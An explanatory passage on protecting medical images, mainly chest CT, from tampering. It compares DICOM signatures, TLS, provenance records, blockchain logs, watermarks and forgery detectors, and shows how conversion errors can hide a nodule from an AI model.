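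A PACS can also break signatures by reformatting files, for example by trimming spaces or writing the same number in another format. DICOM's rules for systems that handle signatures and reformat files require them to verify incoming signatures wherever possible. Before sending the file on, they must remove any signatures that the reformatting may have invalidated and add a new one over what they were able to verify. The AI server then depends on the PACS having checked properly, since the scanner's own signature may be gone.

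A stricter DICOM alternative requires the archive to pass on every value bit for bit. The example archive in DICOM's *Conformance* (2022) meets this standard only if slices arrive and leave in an encoding that states each attribute's data type. Without the types, a receiver may be unable to rebuild the signed bytes for attributes it doesn't know, such as a manufacturer's private ones. For the nodule model, this alternative is preferable because the AI server can check the scanner's signature directly. The server must do this before its conversion software runs, because the signature will not match the resampled block of numbers that the model receives.

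### Old hash functions and the planned update

DICOM still lets signers use MD5 and SHA-1, two hash functions that cryptographers consider broken, and requires every system that verifies signatures to accept both. The security risk is smaller than this suggests.

Researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash, which is called a collision. To exploit a collision, an attacker has to design both files before the scanner signs one of them. Someone who controlled the reconstruction software might craft a harmless slice and a forged slice with matching hashes, let the scanner sign the harmless one, and replace it with the forged one later.

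An attacker who finds a signed chest CT already in the PACS has a much harder problem, because they need a forged slice that matches a hash they had no part in choosing. Nobody has published a practical way to do that, even for MD5. An old SHA-1 signature therefore still exposes an edit made today, provided the signing key was strong and stayed secret. An outsider also can't exploit the rule on verification by replacing a modern signature with an MD5 one, because creating the MD5 signature also requires the private key. The danger comes from continuing to create new signatures with the old functions.

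In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues presented an update to DICOM, listed as Supplement 254. Its new signature profiles would allow only hash functions from the newer SHA-2 and SHA-3 families, require RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits and add signatures based on elliptic curves, another kind of public-key cryptography. These rules would apply only to products that adopt the profiles. Because the March version is a draft, a hospital can't yet assume that new scanners will follow it.

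A hospital that wants to sign images today might also struggle to obtain a certificate that fully complies with the standard. According to the draft, the current profiles call for a certificate format from 1993, which Zhang and colleagues say most certificate authorities, systems and software libraries no longer support.

The draft states that systems will still be able to verify old signatures, but its proposed approach would let a product support only the new profiles, and such a product could not verify them. Manufacturers could avoid this by supporting both the old and new profiles. The draft also does not specify which signatures should replace RSA and elliptic curves if quantum computers become powerful enough to break them. This matters more for scans than for web traffic because hospitals keep scans for many years.

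### What TLS adds

TLS encrypts the connection between two machines and lets the receiver detect any change made in transit. If the hospital in the CT-GAN experiment had set it up properly on every connection, the computer that the researchers hid on the scanner's cable could not have read slices or replaced them unnoticed. Mirsky and colleagues recommend encryption with proper certificates throughout the PACS network, although the PACS supplier told them that some systems do not support it. DICOM's *Update BCP Secure Communications Profiles* (2022) has since tightened the standard's requirements by retiring the profiles that let machines fall back to the outdated TLS versions 1.0 and 1.1.

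TLS protects the file only until the receiving machine decrypts it. The chest CT may travel from the scanner to a router, then to the PACS and the AI server, and each of these machines holds an ordinary file that its administrator or malware can edit. If the PACS sends an edited slice, TLS delivers it without detecting the edit.

TLS also leaves nothing that anyone could check afterwards. Yadav and Arakeri (2026), in *Secure near-lossless medical image compression and encryption with image-specific post-quantum key management*, point out that its keys last only for a session and aren't linked to a particular image. A radiologist who opens last year's scan for comparison can't use them to find out whether it has changed in the archive. A signature travels with the file and can be used to detect such a change, but it doesn't hide the patient's data from an eavesdropper, so a hospital needs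 both TLS and signatures.

Yadav and Arakeri propose encrypting each image with its own key, tied to its DICOM identifiers, and adding a code that lets the receiver detect tampering before decrypting. They tested the design on MRI scans, not CT. The design compresses images with a small loss, so the receiver can confirm that nobody altered the compressed version, but a signature made at the scanner would no longer match the pixels. The sender and receiver also share the secret used to create the tamper code, so the code couldn't settle a dispute between them, because either could have created it.

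### Provenance records

A signature shows that the signed attributes haven't changed, but not how the scan came to look as it does. A provenance record is meant to supply that history, such as whether software removed noise before the radiologist saw the scan.

The best-known format for recording the history of ordinary photographs and video comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A C2PA manifest is a signed list of statements about how someone made or edited a file, with a hash that ties the list to the content. When an editing program saves a new version, the new manifest can refer to the previous one, forming a chain. OpenAI attaches C2PA manifests to images from ChatGPT. A manifest would expose a fake X-ray made with ChatGPT only if the forger left it in place, and a screenshot of the image does not carry the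 manifest.

PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, is a vocabulary for describing history and does not include a signature. It distinguishes entities (things), activities (what happened to them) and agents (who or what was responsible). For the chest CT, the original series would be an entity, noise removal an activity, and the software that removed the noise an agent. The cleaned series would be a second entity linked to the original, so a radiologist who suspected that the software had removed a small lesion would know which series to open.

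There appears to be no published standard for putting a C2PA manifest inside a DICOM file. A hospital could keep the manifest in a separate file, but a hash over the whole DICOM file would stop matching as soon as the PACS corrected a name or trimmed padding. DICOM's own signatures avoid much of this problem because they cover only selected attributes. PROV has a looser connection to hospital systems through FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. FHIR's provenance entries follow the PROV model and can refer to an imaging study, but they are separate from the image file and do not protect its pixels unless they also contain a hash or signature.

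DICOM has its own fields for much of the same history. They can record which images software used to make a new one, which equipment contributed, and what a value was before someone corrected it. A hospital that wants a history of its scans would probably do better to fill in and sign these fields than to wait for a C2PA version. Without a signature, anyone who can edit the pixels can usually edit the history too.

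### Blockchain registries

Some researchers propose recording the fingerprints of medical images on a blockchain, a log that several organisations keep jointly. To judge what that adds, it helps to compare it with a log that one hospital keeps alone. For each new record *r*, the hospital can compute a hash that also covers the hash of the previous entry:

*h*(new) = hash of [*h*(previous), *r*]

If someone changes an old record, every later hash stops matching. The hospital can sign the latest hash every night and have an outside service timestamp it. If someone later rewrote the log, it would no longer match the timestamped hashes.

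With a blockchain, several members hold copies of the log and have to agree on each new entry, so one administrator can't quietly delete it or show one version to an auditor and another to a court. This helps when hospitals, an AI supplier and the sponsor of a drug trial all need the same log but don't trust any one of them to keep it. The advantage is hard to see inside a single hospital, where the same IT department would probably run every copy.

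The blockchain does not need to store the scans. Yadav and Arakeri's blockchain holds only a fingerprint of the encryption key, a hash of the DICOM identifiers and a hash of the encrypted image, so it exposes no pixels or names. To restore a scan that someone has altered, the hospital needs a clean copy stored elsewhere.

*Provenance-Driven Reliable Semantic Medical Image Vector Reconstruction via Lightweight Blockchain-Verified Latent Fingerprints* (Rasheed and Al-Mamun, 2025) lists the drawbacks of conventional blockchains. Reaching agreement takes members time and computing power, the growing log takes up storage and bandwidth, and the software is often designed for members that are always online, which hospitals are not. The paper's lighter design took about 204 milliseconds to verify an image. If each slice counted as an image and the system checked them one after another, a 600-slice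 CT would take about two minutes, which is tolerable for a routine follow-up but too long for a suspected stroke.

The system in the same paper uses AI to repair damaged medical images and records a fingerprint of each result. Rasheed and Al-Mamun report that every repaired image passed the provenance check. The check confirms only that an image is the one the system recorded, and no engineering can make it confirm that the tissue the AI filled in was ever inside the patient.

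If an attacker adds a nodule to a chest CT before anyone registers the scan on a blockchain, the forgery gets a valid hash, and later checks will confirm only that nobody has altered it since. A signed log has the same weakness, so the choice between them matters much less than how early the hospital makes the first record and how well it protects the machine that makes it. In slides arguing against routine signatures, Clunie lists blockchain as a purported panacea to beware of, which seems fair for most hospitals.

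### Whether signing is worth the trouble

In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues found that some PACS suppliers offered signatures, but the researchers had never seen the feature in use. Clunie, who calls signing "unusual, unnecessary, expensive", agrees that hospitals rarely sign scans but doesn't think that is a mistake.

Clunie's first adjective needs a small qualification. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (Nikolov, Amorim and colleagues, 2025) describes automated hash checks as increasingly common in research image archives and recommends SHA-256 or MD5. However, these checks are meant to catch network errors and decaying disks, so they are not evidence that hospitals sign clinical scans.

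Toolkits for signing images already exist, so software support isn't the main barrier. OFFIS's *SiCreatorProfile Class Reference* documents an implementation of the Creator profile in DCMTK, an open-source toolkit for building DICOM software, and LEADTOOLS's *Working with DICOM Digital Signatures* covers similar functions in a commercial toolkit. But manufacturers still have to build these functions into their products. A hospital needs a scanner that signs images, a PACS that preserves the signature, and a viewer and AI server that check it, quite possibly from four different companies. Each company has little reason to go first until the others take part.

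Computing time isn't the main barrier to signing images at the scanner. A CT scan with 157 million voxels at two bytes each is about 314 megabytes, which an ordinary processor can hash in a second or two. Signing a few hundred slices should add a few seconds at most.

The expense is more likely to come from managing the keys. Under DICOM, service or installation engineers are expected to set up the scanner's key and certificate, and each hospital decides how to issue and distribute certificates. Someone must then renew the certificates over the many years a scanner stays in use, revoke them if keys are stolen, and keep the old ones so that archived scans remain verifiable. An engineer who can install a private key may also be able to copy it, unless the scanner keeps it in a chip that never releases it. If a manufacturer saved money by putting the same key in every scanner, a thief who obtained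 it could forge signatures for all of them. Neither Clunie nor Mirsky and colleagues estimate these costs, so "expensive" remains an informed opinion.

It is easier to argue that signatures are unnecessary against accidents than against deliberate tampering, and Clunie himself warns in his slides that running AI in-house brings foreign code into the hospital and makes its systems more complex and less secure. Zhang and colleagues add that regulators in the European Union, the United States and China increasingly demand protection for the integrity and authenticity of medical data. That may persuade manufacturers to support signatures even if hospitals don't ask for them.

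On balance, Mirsky and colleagues have the better argument about detection. A signature from the scanner would expose a CT-GAN edit made on the cable or in the PACS, however realistic the nodule looked. No radiologist in their experiment could do this. But a signature only helps if someone checks it, and malware on the scanner's own workstation could alter the slices before signing. A hospital might sensibly start by asking for signatures when it buys a new scanner and having the AI server verify them automatically, instead of trying to convert its whole archive.

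A hospital that signs images at its own scanners would still have trouble with discs that patients bring from other clinics. Even if the other clinic's scanner signed the files, the hospital can rely on the signature only if it can recognise the clinic's certificate, so the two need a certificate authority they both trust. As long as most clinics don't sign their images, an unsigned disc will look no more suspicious than any other.

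## Watermarks and forgery detectors

A failed signature doesn't show where a CT slice has changed, and a disc from another clinic may have no signature to check. Researchers have tried to solve these problems with watermarks and forgery detectors. A watermark is a signal that software hides in the pixels of a genuine image, so that damage to the signal can later reveal an edit. A forgery detector doesn't need a hidden signal, because it estimates from the pixels alone whether software generated or edited the image.

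### What different watermarks survive

A fragile watermark breaks when the pixels change. The simplest version makes each pixel value odd or even to match a secret pattern, which changes no value by more than one. If someone pastes a nodule into the scan without knowing the pattern, about half of the pasted pixels won't match it. But lossy compression also breaks the watermark, just as it invalidates a digital signature.

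Designers of semi-fragile watermarks try to avoid this by making the mark survive processing they consider harmless, though they differ on what counts as harmless. *A fast and semi-fragile high-capacity digital watermarking system for MRI images* (George, George and Manuel, 2026) describes a mark designed to survive transmission noise but break under lossy compression. The mark hides the patient's name, sex and age in the scan. To read it, the receiver needs a mathematical transform of the original scan, which the sender supplies in encrypted form. Because the transform is reversible, the receiver could use it to rebuild the original scan and compare that directly with the received one, without any watermark.

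Robust watermarks survive compression, resizing and cropping, and usually record where an image came from. Google and Meta have such systems for marking AI-generated images. A robust watermark in a chest CT would probably also survive the insertion of a nodule, so a hospital that reads it correctly learns something about the scan's origin but very little about whether the scan has been altered.

A reversible watermark lets software remove the mark and restore every original pixel value. This matters more in medicine than in photography, because doctors and models take measurements from the pixels. Reversible watermarks also work with digital signatures, because if the scanner signs the slice before the software marks it, the signature becomes valid again once the software removes the mark.

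### A worked example with four pixels

Difference expansion, an early reversible method, hides one bit in a pair of neighbouring pixels by roughly doubling the difference between them. For pixels *a* and *b*, the software computes the average *m*, rounded down, and the difference *d* = *a* − *b*. The new difference is

*d*′ = 2*d* + bit

and the new pixels are *m* + (*d*′ + 1)/2 and *m* − *d*′/2, with both halves rounded down. The average stays the same, so the receiver can compute it from the marked pixels.

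Suppose a small block of the chest CT has the values 105, 102, 98 and 97. As a toy check, the software adds them up and takes the remainder after dividing by 4. The sum is 402 and the remainder is 2, or 10 in binary. The software hides the 1 in one pair and the 0 in the other:

- For 105 and 102, *m* is 103 and *d* is 3. Hiding a 1 makes the difference 7, so the pixels become 107 and 100.
- For 98 and 97, *m* is 97 and *d* is 1. Hiding a 0 makes the difference 2, so the pixels become 98 and 96.

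The receiver reads the mark by taking each odd difference as a 1 and each even difference as a 0. Halving each difference and rounding down gives the original difference, which is combined with the average to restore the original pixels. The receiver then repeats the toy check on the restored values. The table shows the result for the untouched block and for a block whose third pixel a forger has brightened from 98 to 103.

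| Block | Marked pixels | Hidden value | Restored pixels | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 107, 100, 98, 96 | 2 | 105, 102, 98, 97 | 2 |
| Edited | 107, 100, 103, 96 | 3 | 105, 102, 101, 98 | 2 |

In the edited block, the hidden value no longer matches the remainder, while the neighbouring blocks still pass, so the receiver knows where the edit is. A check this short would miss about a quarter of random edits, and anyone who knew the rule could recompute the hidden value. A practical scheme would use a longer code that depends on a secret key. A block of 8 × 8 pixels contains 32 pairs, so it can hold a 32-bit code, and a random edit would then pass about once in four billion attempts.

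The method restores the original only where nobody has edited the image. The 101 and 98 in the table are meaningless, and if the forger had erased a nodule in that part of the image, removing the watermark would not bring it back.

A hospital could also locate edits without changing the pixels by storing a signed hash of each block in the image's metadata. The watermark, unlike the hashes, would survive if someone stripped the metadata. However, exporting a slice as an ordinary picture often also reduces the number of grey levels, and that would destroy a fragile watermark like this one.

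### VeriOrigin

*VeriOrigin* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) combines a robust mark, a tamper-sensitive mark and exact restoration in one system. It splits the pixels into two sets, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. One neural network uses the white squares to compute small changes to the black ones, and another uses the changed black squares to compute changes to the white ones. The receiver can undo these changes in reverse order, using the black squares to recompute and subtract the changes to the white ones, then using the restored white squares to do the same for the black ones. The system runs the embedding procedure twice, once for a 100-bit message about the image's origin and once for a pattern that shows where someone has edited the image.

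The researchers mostly worked with photographs, but they also tested 76 samples from one CT series and 24 from one brain MRI study. VeriOrigin restored all 100 exactly. They then planted two to four artificial edits in each image and compared the area that the software marked as edited with the true area, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × overlap / (marked area + true area)

A perfect match scores 1. On CT, VeriOrigin scored 0.952 and GenPTW, a competing watermark, scored 0.872. On MRI, VeriOrigin fell to 0.715, behind GenPTW at 0.750 and marginally behind ManTraNet, a detector that needs no watermark, at 0.717. Embedding VeriOrigin's watermark therefore brought no benefit in locating edits on these MRI images. Chen and colleagues do not explain the drop, and one patient's brain is too small a sample to show whether VeriOrigin performs worse on MRI in general.

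The CT result also needs caution. VeriOrigin located the edits on an eight-bit version of each scan, in which one grey level covers 257 of the original values. A solid nodule and the lung around it would typically differ by only three or four grey levels. The planted edits were simple rectangles, so the score doesn't show how well VeriOrigin would find a realistic forged nodule like those from CT-GAN.

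The mark also changes the scan substantially. Chen and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 36.34 decibels on 16-bit CT, which corresponds to a typical change of about 1,000 units per pixel. On most CT scans, that is about the difference in density between air and water. Software would have to remove the mark before a radiologist or a nodule model could sensibly use the scan. VeriOrigin can therefore protect a scan in storage and in transit, but the hospital must also trust the program that removes the mark.

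The published embedding procedure doesn't use a secret key either, so an attacker with a copy of the trained networks could presumably remove the mark, add a nodule and mark the scan again. A scanner's signature would be harder to bypass.

### When a manifest and a watermark contradict each other

A signed C2PA manifest and a watermark can contradict each other and still pass their separate checks, so using them together does not ensure that each covers for the other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 500 AI-generated images. Each image had a watermark identifying it as AI-generated and a valid manifest that described it as edited by a human and left out its AI origin. The C2PA specification permits this omission. All 500 images passed both checks.

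When the researchers uploaded one of these images to a public website for verifying manifests, the site displayed it as human-edited. The site did not look for a watermark, and its only warning was about the certificate, which the researchers had issued themselves. The contradiction remained after compression, cropping and a simulated screenshot, because the watermark was still readable in every image.

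The remedy is a simple program that reads the watermark and the manifest and compares them. Nemecek and colleagues wrote one that correctly classified all 3,500 of their test images. But they tested only one watermark, which was unusually robust, and included no medical images or genuine photographs with honest manifests. The program also can't find a contradiction if a forger manages to remove the watermark.

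An insurer that receives X-rays as ordinary picture files could use such a comparison. It is less useful inside a hospital, where scans normally carry neither signal.

### What detectors look for

Without a watermark, a detector has to rely on traces left by the forgery. Image generators can produce textures that are slightly too regular, or relationships between neighbouring pixel values that are rare in real scans. A local edit may leave a visible seam, or noise that does not match its surroundings.

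Tiny flaws in a camera's sensor leave the same faint pattern in every picture it takes, so investigators can also find an object pasted into a photograph by looking for where the pattern is missing. This method is unlikely to work well on CT. Scanner software computes each pixel from X-ray measurements at many angles, so a flaw in one detector element spreads across the slice instead of marking one spot. The noise also varies with the patient's size, the radiation dose and the reconstruction settings.

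The experiments with VeriOrigin show that a hospital can't assume a detector made for photographs will work on CT images. Chen and colleagues ran three such detectors on the same edited CT images. MVSS-Net, which examines noise as well as the visible picture, had an F1 score of 0.000, while PSCC-Net scored 0.123 and ManTraNet 0.324. In the example they show, ManTraNet marked the edge of the lung instead of the edit. None of the three relies on camera noise alone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the low scores.

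### Detectors trained on medical images

The next step was to train detectors on medical forgeries, which required large collections of them. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedForensics, a set of 116,000 images, half real and half made by twelve AI generators. It covers ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides, MRI, CT and X-ray.

Their detector starts from CLIP, a general model trained to match pictures with text, and adds two sets of filters. One set suppresses the visible content to expose relationships between neighbouring pixels, and the other picks up odd textures at several scales. At test time the detector also compares the image with 16 real and 16 generated examples. It classified 91.6% of images correctly on average, with 92.7% for CT and 83.4% for X-rays. Seven earlier detectors, which the researchers retrained on the same data, averaged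 between 60.5% and 71.8%.

These averages come from generators whose images the detector was trained on. In MedForensics, all the generated CT images come from one generator and all the generated X-rays from another, so the figure of 92.7% is weak evidence about CT forgeries in general. Li and colleagues ran one test with an unfamiliar generator, which made retinal images, and accuracy was 86.6%. Giving the detector a few examples from that generator raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points.

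MedForensics contains only wholly generated images. *MedForge*, by a different team (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), covers local edits with MedForge-90K, a dataset built from chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. It has 30,000 real images, 30,000 healthy images to which an AI editor added a lesion (an area of diseased tissue), and 30,000 diseased images from which an editor removed one. The team used ten editors, including commercial ones from Google and OpenAI. Their detector, MedForge-Reasoner, is a vision-language model that marks a suspicious area, explains what is wrong with it and then gives a verdict.

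The team trained it three times, leaving out some forgeries in two of the runs, and tested it on the same kind of mixed set each time.

| Left out of training | Average accuracy | Genuine images called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.23% | 0.76% |
| Four of the ten editors | 93.94% | 7.14% |
| All added lesions | 95.93% | 4.76% |

The detector probably did worse on unfamiliar forgeries than the averages suggest, because the test set still contained many familiar ones. It was 93.39% accurate on the added lesions it had never trained on. The team did not report a separate figure for the four unfamiliar editors, but if the detector still caught about 99% of forgeries from the other six, it must have caught roughly 87% from these four. The rise in false alarms is at least as worrying, because a hospital sees far more genuine images than forged ones.

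The explanations may appeal to radiologists, who would reasonably want a reason before distrusting a scan, but they didn't improve detection. A version that gave only a verdict was slightly more accurate, at 99.42%. The areas MedForge-Reasoner marked also matched the true edits only loosely, with an overlap of 0.31, where 1 is perfect.

Neither MedForensics nor MedForge-90K contains edited CT images, the type of forgery that matters most for the patient with the lung nodule. The forged CT images in MedForensics are all generated, and the edited images in MedForge-90K are of other kinds, since it has no CT.

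### A test with images from elsewhere

A research archive that accepts chest X-rays from strangers has much the same problem as a hospital with an unsigned disc. Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, studied what such an archive could learn from automated checks. They argue that it should keep three questions separate:

1. Is the image technically good enough to use?
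2. Do the pixels look generated?
3. Does an independent record support the claim that this is an X-ray of a real patient, and does it permit the intended use?

A generated X-ray is harmless if the submitter declares it as artificial training material, but it is false evidence if presented as a real examination. The pixels are the same either way, so analyzing them cannot determine whether the submitter's claim is true.

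The researchers used MedGemma, a medical vision-language model from Google, to assess quality. To determine origin, they trained a simple classifier on image features extracted by another vision model, DINOv3. The training data consisted of 1,500 genuine X-rays from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection and 1,500 fakes attributed to a generator called Cheff. The training data did not include SynthCheX, a collection of images from another generator that supplied most of the test fakes.

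The classifier gives each image *x* a suspicion score *s*(*x*), and someone has to decide how high a score is too high. The researchers scored another 3,000 genuine NIH images for comparison and calculated what statisticians call a conformal p-value:

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of comparison images scoring at least *s*(*x*)) / (3,000 + 1)

An image was flagged if its p-value was 0.05 or less. If 149 of the comparison images score at least as high as the new one, *p* is 150/3,001, which is just under 0.05, so the image is flagged. If 150 score at least as high, *p* is just over 0.05 and the image is not flagged. A p-value of 0.03 means that about 3% of genuine images look at least as suspicious as this one, not that the image has a 3% chance of being genuine.

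This method is appealing because it is guaranteed to flag no more than 5% of genuine images on average, however poor the classifier is. The guarantee holds only if the new genuine images are exchangeable with the comparison images, which roughly means that both sets come from the same source and went through the same processing.

Under those conditions the check worked well. It flagged 110 of 2,297 genuine NIH images (4.8%), all 1,000 Cheff images and 4,677 of 5,000 SynthCheX images (93.5%). Of the 323 SynthCheX images it missed, 152 also passed the quality check.

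Shahriyar and colleagues also tested whether a dishonest submitter could do better by choosing the most convincing fakes. They had another AI model pick 20 images from a pool of 1,000. This raised the number that passed the quality check from 12 to 19 for Cheff and from 8 to 17 for SynthCheX. Choosing images this way did not help against both checks combined. No Cheff image passed both, and at most two of the 20 SynthCheX images did. The submitter got no feedback from the archive, and one who could try repeatedly might learn more.

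### What compression and a change of hospital do

Saving the images as JPEGs at quality 75, an ordinary setting for pictures on the web, made the results much worse. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For SynthCheX, JPEG compression reduced the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.841. Shrinking the images to 128 pixels and then enlarging them lowered it to 0.828.

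| Processing | Threshold | Genuine images flagged | SynthCheX images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Original | 820 of 1,000 | 987 of 1,000 |
| JPEG | Reset for JPEG | 65 of 1,000 | 486 of 1,000 |
| Shrinking | Original | 807 of 1,000 | 978 of 1,000 |
| Shrinking | Reset for shrinking | 117 of 1,000 | 595 of 1,000 |

With the original threshold, the detector flags nearly every image, genuine or fake, so it still seems to catch nearly all the fakes. Resetting the threshold on genuine images with the same processing removes most of the false alarms, but the detector then misses about half of the JPEG fakes. Training the classifier on processed images raised its detection rate on SynthCheX images by about 15 percentage points on average across 13 kinds of processing.

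A change of hospital was just as damaging. At the original threshold, the classifier flagged 568 of 957 genuine X-rays (59.4%) from Open-I, a collection from Indiana University. A second classifier, based on MedGemma's image features, flagged 152 (15.9%), still three times the intended rate. MedForge-Reasoner also misclassified 178 of 300 genuine NIH images as fake. The comparison is a little unfair because that detector is meant to detect local edits in a different set of images, but a hospital that downloaded it would face the same mismatch.

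This is probably because the detectors partly learn to recognise which collection an image came from. Shahriyar and colleagues trained a much cruder classifier on six statistics of the pixel values, and it still caught more than half of the fakes. Brightness and contrast alone evidently separate these collections to some extent. A detector may therefore flag a genuine X-ray from an unfamiliar machine only because it differs from the genuine images it was trained on.

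### Ten forgeries among 100,000 images

Suppose a hospital runs the detector on 100,000 images, of which 10 are forged, and that it performs as well as it did on the NIH and SynthCheX images. It catches 93.5% of the 10 forgeries, or about 9. It also flags 5% of the 99,990 genuine images, or about 5,000. The share of flagged images that are really forged is

9.35 / (9.35 + 4,999.5) ≈ 0.19%

which is about one in 535. If a radiologist spent five minutes on each flagged image, the hospital would pay for more than 400 hours of work to find nine forgeries, and the radiologist might well fail to recognise them.

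The hospital could make the threshold stricter, but with 3,000 comparison images the conformal method cannot produce a p-value below 1/3,001. At that threshold, the hospital should still expect up to about 33 false alarms, and the detector would probably catch fewer than nine of the forgeries. For half of the alarms to be right, the hospital would need more than 10,000 comparison images and a detector that still caught nearly every forgery at a far stricter threshold. Shahriyar and colleagues did not show that their detector could do this.

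False alarms are a bigger problem in CT if the detector examines one slice at a time. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per slice, a genuine scan of 400 slices would have 20 flagged slices on average. A CT detector would have to judge each scan as a whole, with a threshold set using whole scans.

### Where a detector is still worth using

The same detector is much more useful when forgery is more common. A flag multiplies the odds that an image is forged by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For the NIH and SynthCheX figures, this ratio is 0.935/0.05, or about 19. If one image in ten is forged, a flagged image has about a two in three chance of being forged.

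Insurance claims may be the best use for forgery detectors, because an insurer can check only the claims that already look odd. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration. An insurer should also ask the clinic for the original DICOM file, partly because claimants often send compressed copies, on which detectors do badly.

When a research submission is wrongly flagged, the archive has to email the submitter, but no diagnosis is delayed. Even so, an archive shouldn't reject flagged images automatically. In the experiment, the quality and origin checks together excluded 662 of the 2,297 genuine images (28.8%), mostly because of the quality check, which passed 83.1% of images taken in the standard position but only 47.5% of those from portable machines. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so an archive that relied on these checks would have too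 few images of the sickest patients. Shahriyar and colleagues recommend keeping a separate record of where each image came from and what the submitter may use it for.

In a hospital, a forgery detector makes the most sense for targeted review. If a nodule has vanished from a follow-up CT, for example, a detector validated on that scanner could help the radiologist decide whether to investigate.

An unsigned disc from another clinic is a harder case. A hospital would most like a detector's help here, but this is also where the threshold is least likely to hold. At the false-alarm rate seen on the Open-I images, the multiplier drops from 19 to about 1.6, even if the detector still catches 93.5% of forgeries, so a flag would be almost no evidence of forgery. The hospital would first have to reset the threshold using many genuine scans from the same clinic. For a single patient, it is quicker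 to ask the clinic to send the original scan directly.

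## Checking the image that actually reaches the model

The nodule model receives a block of numbers that conversion software computes from the DICOM files, and the scanner's signature doesn't cover that block. If the conversion introduces an error, the signature in the PACS stays valid and the radiologist sees the correct scan, but the model analyses incorrect data.

### How conversion can hide a nodule

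The software first decodes each slice, undoing any compression to recover the stored pixel values. It then converts them to Hounsfield units (HU), the CT density scale, on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000. The formula is in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2026c* (2026), a part of the standard published by the National Electrical Manufacturers Association:

HU = *m* × stored value + *b*

The slope *m* and the intercept *b* are in the file's metadata. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1,024, a stored value of 1,054 means 30 HU.

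Next comes windowing, in which the software keeps a limited range of densities and clips everything outside it to the nearest limit. For a window with centre *c* and width *w*, the windowing formula in Innolitics's copy of the standard gives this result on a scale from 0 to 1:

*y* = (HU − *c*)/*w* + 0.5

The lung-nodule software in *Segmentation-Guided Hybrid Deep Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Detection and Risk Prediction* keeps densities from −1,000 to 400 HU and normalises them to the same 0-to-1 scale.

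Suppose software receives a chest CT with a solid nodule at 30 HU, a ground-glass nodule (a fainter, hazy kind) at −600 HU, and normal lung at −850 HU. The table shows the numbers that reach the model after correct conversion and after each of three mistakes.

| Conversion | Solid nodule | Ground-glass nodule | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Intercept of −1,024 applied twice | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
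| −1,024 used, but the file specifies −8,192 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft-tissue window (−160 to 240 HU) | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

Applying the intercept twice makes both nodules practically as black as the lung around them. The viewer still shows them because it reads the original file and applies the intercept once. *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT* (2025) points out that no later step can recover the information that clipping has removed.

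This mistake is easy to make because some programs convert the values automatically and others don't. Kitware's *DICOM Rescale Intercept / Rescale Slope and ITK* (2014) describes the formula as linking the values on disk to the values in memory, so a program that uses the ITK imaging toolkit should receive HU. The pydicom library returns the stored values by default. Research datasets also differ in whether their values are already converted. *SliceWorld* (2026), a paper on a model that writes CT reports, omits the conversion because its dataset already contained HU.

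The wrong intercept in the third row could come from software that always uses −1,024. For some CT images, NEMA recommends −1,024 for 12-bit files but −8,192 for 16-bit ones, so the software might work for years until the hospital buys a scanner that produces 16-bit files. Files that hold a whole series also store the intercept in a separate part of the metadata, where simple file-reading software might miss it.

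A narrow window can hide a nodule even when the software works as designed. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) describes a lung-tumour model whose software clips everything below −400 HU, which would erase the ground-glass nodule in the example. *Impact of train- and test-time Hounsfield unit window variation on CT segmentation* (Abboud and Kadoury, 2023) reports that changing the window at test time can significantly affect a model that outlines liver lesions.

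The software also has to stack the slices and resample them to a fixed spacing. If it reverses their order without correcting the orientation, the model receives a mirror image of the body, with the heart on the wrong side. If the slices are 2.5 mm apart and the software assumes 1 mm, a nodule 10 mm tall appears 4 mm tall.

Such faults turn up in published data. In *blank nifti header*, a user of one CT dataset reported that its file headers lacked the spacing, orientation and rescaling values, so a viewer displayed the scans incorrectly. The values were in a separate spreadsheet. In *The HU value (-3024) in the mha file should be -1024* (2025), a participant in LUNA25, a lung-nodule competition, found an impossible density of −3,024 in the background of the scans. An organiser agreed that the value should be −1,024 but did not replace the files. Adding an intercept of −1,024 to −2,000, a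 common filler value outside the scanned area, gives −3,024. Under the DICOM standard, software should handle filler values before rescaling, so the conversion had probably skipped that step. Clipping at −1,000 would make this fault harmless, but software that scaled each scan from its lowest value to its highest would lose contrast in the lung.

### Lossy conversion of tissue slides

A conversion can also change the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. In *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance*, Mayer, Fliedner and colleagues (2025) studied this in digital pathology, where scanners turn glass slides of tissue into very large images. Many scanners save these images in the manufacturer's own format, which hospitals convert to DICOM for long-term storage. The study's images were already JPEG-compressed, and both conversion programs decompressed and recompressed them, losing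 some image information.

AI models trained to tell original images from converted ones often succeeded, even though a pathologist and several scientists saw no difference when they compared the images side by side.

The researchers then trained four models to recognise cancer in bladder or ovarian tissue. One was ResNet18, a general image network, and the others (cTransPath, Virchow and Virchow2) used networks pretrained on tissue slides. The researchers varied the training data and the resolution to create 64 scenarios. They trained each model 50 times per scenario and tested it on the original images and both converted versions.

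Conversion made no statistically significant difference in 59 of the 64 scenarios, and some of the other five changes were improvements. The worst drop was in a Virchow model trained on a small set of bladder slides, which lost about 4% in accuracy and 0.07 in AUROC. The drop was consistent across the 50 repetitions, but the hospital had only 17 bladder slides, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

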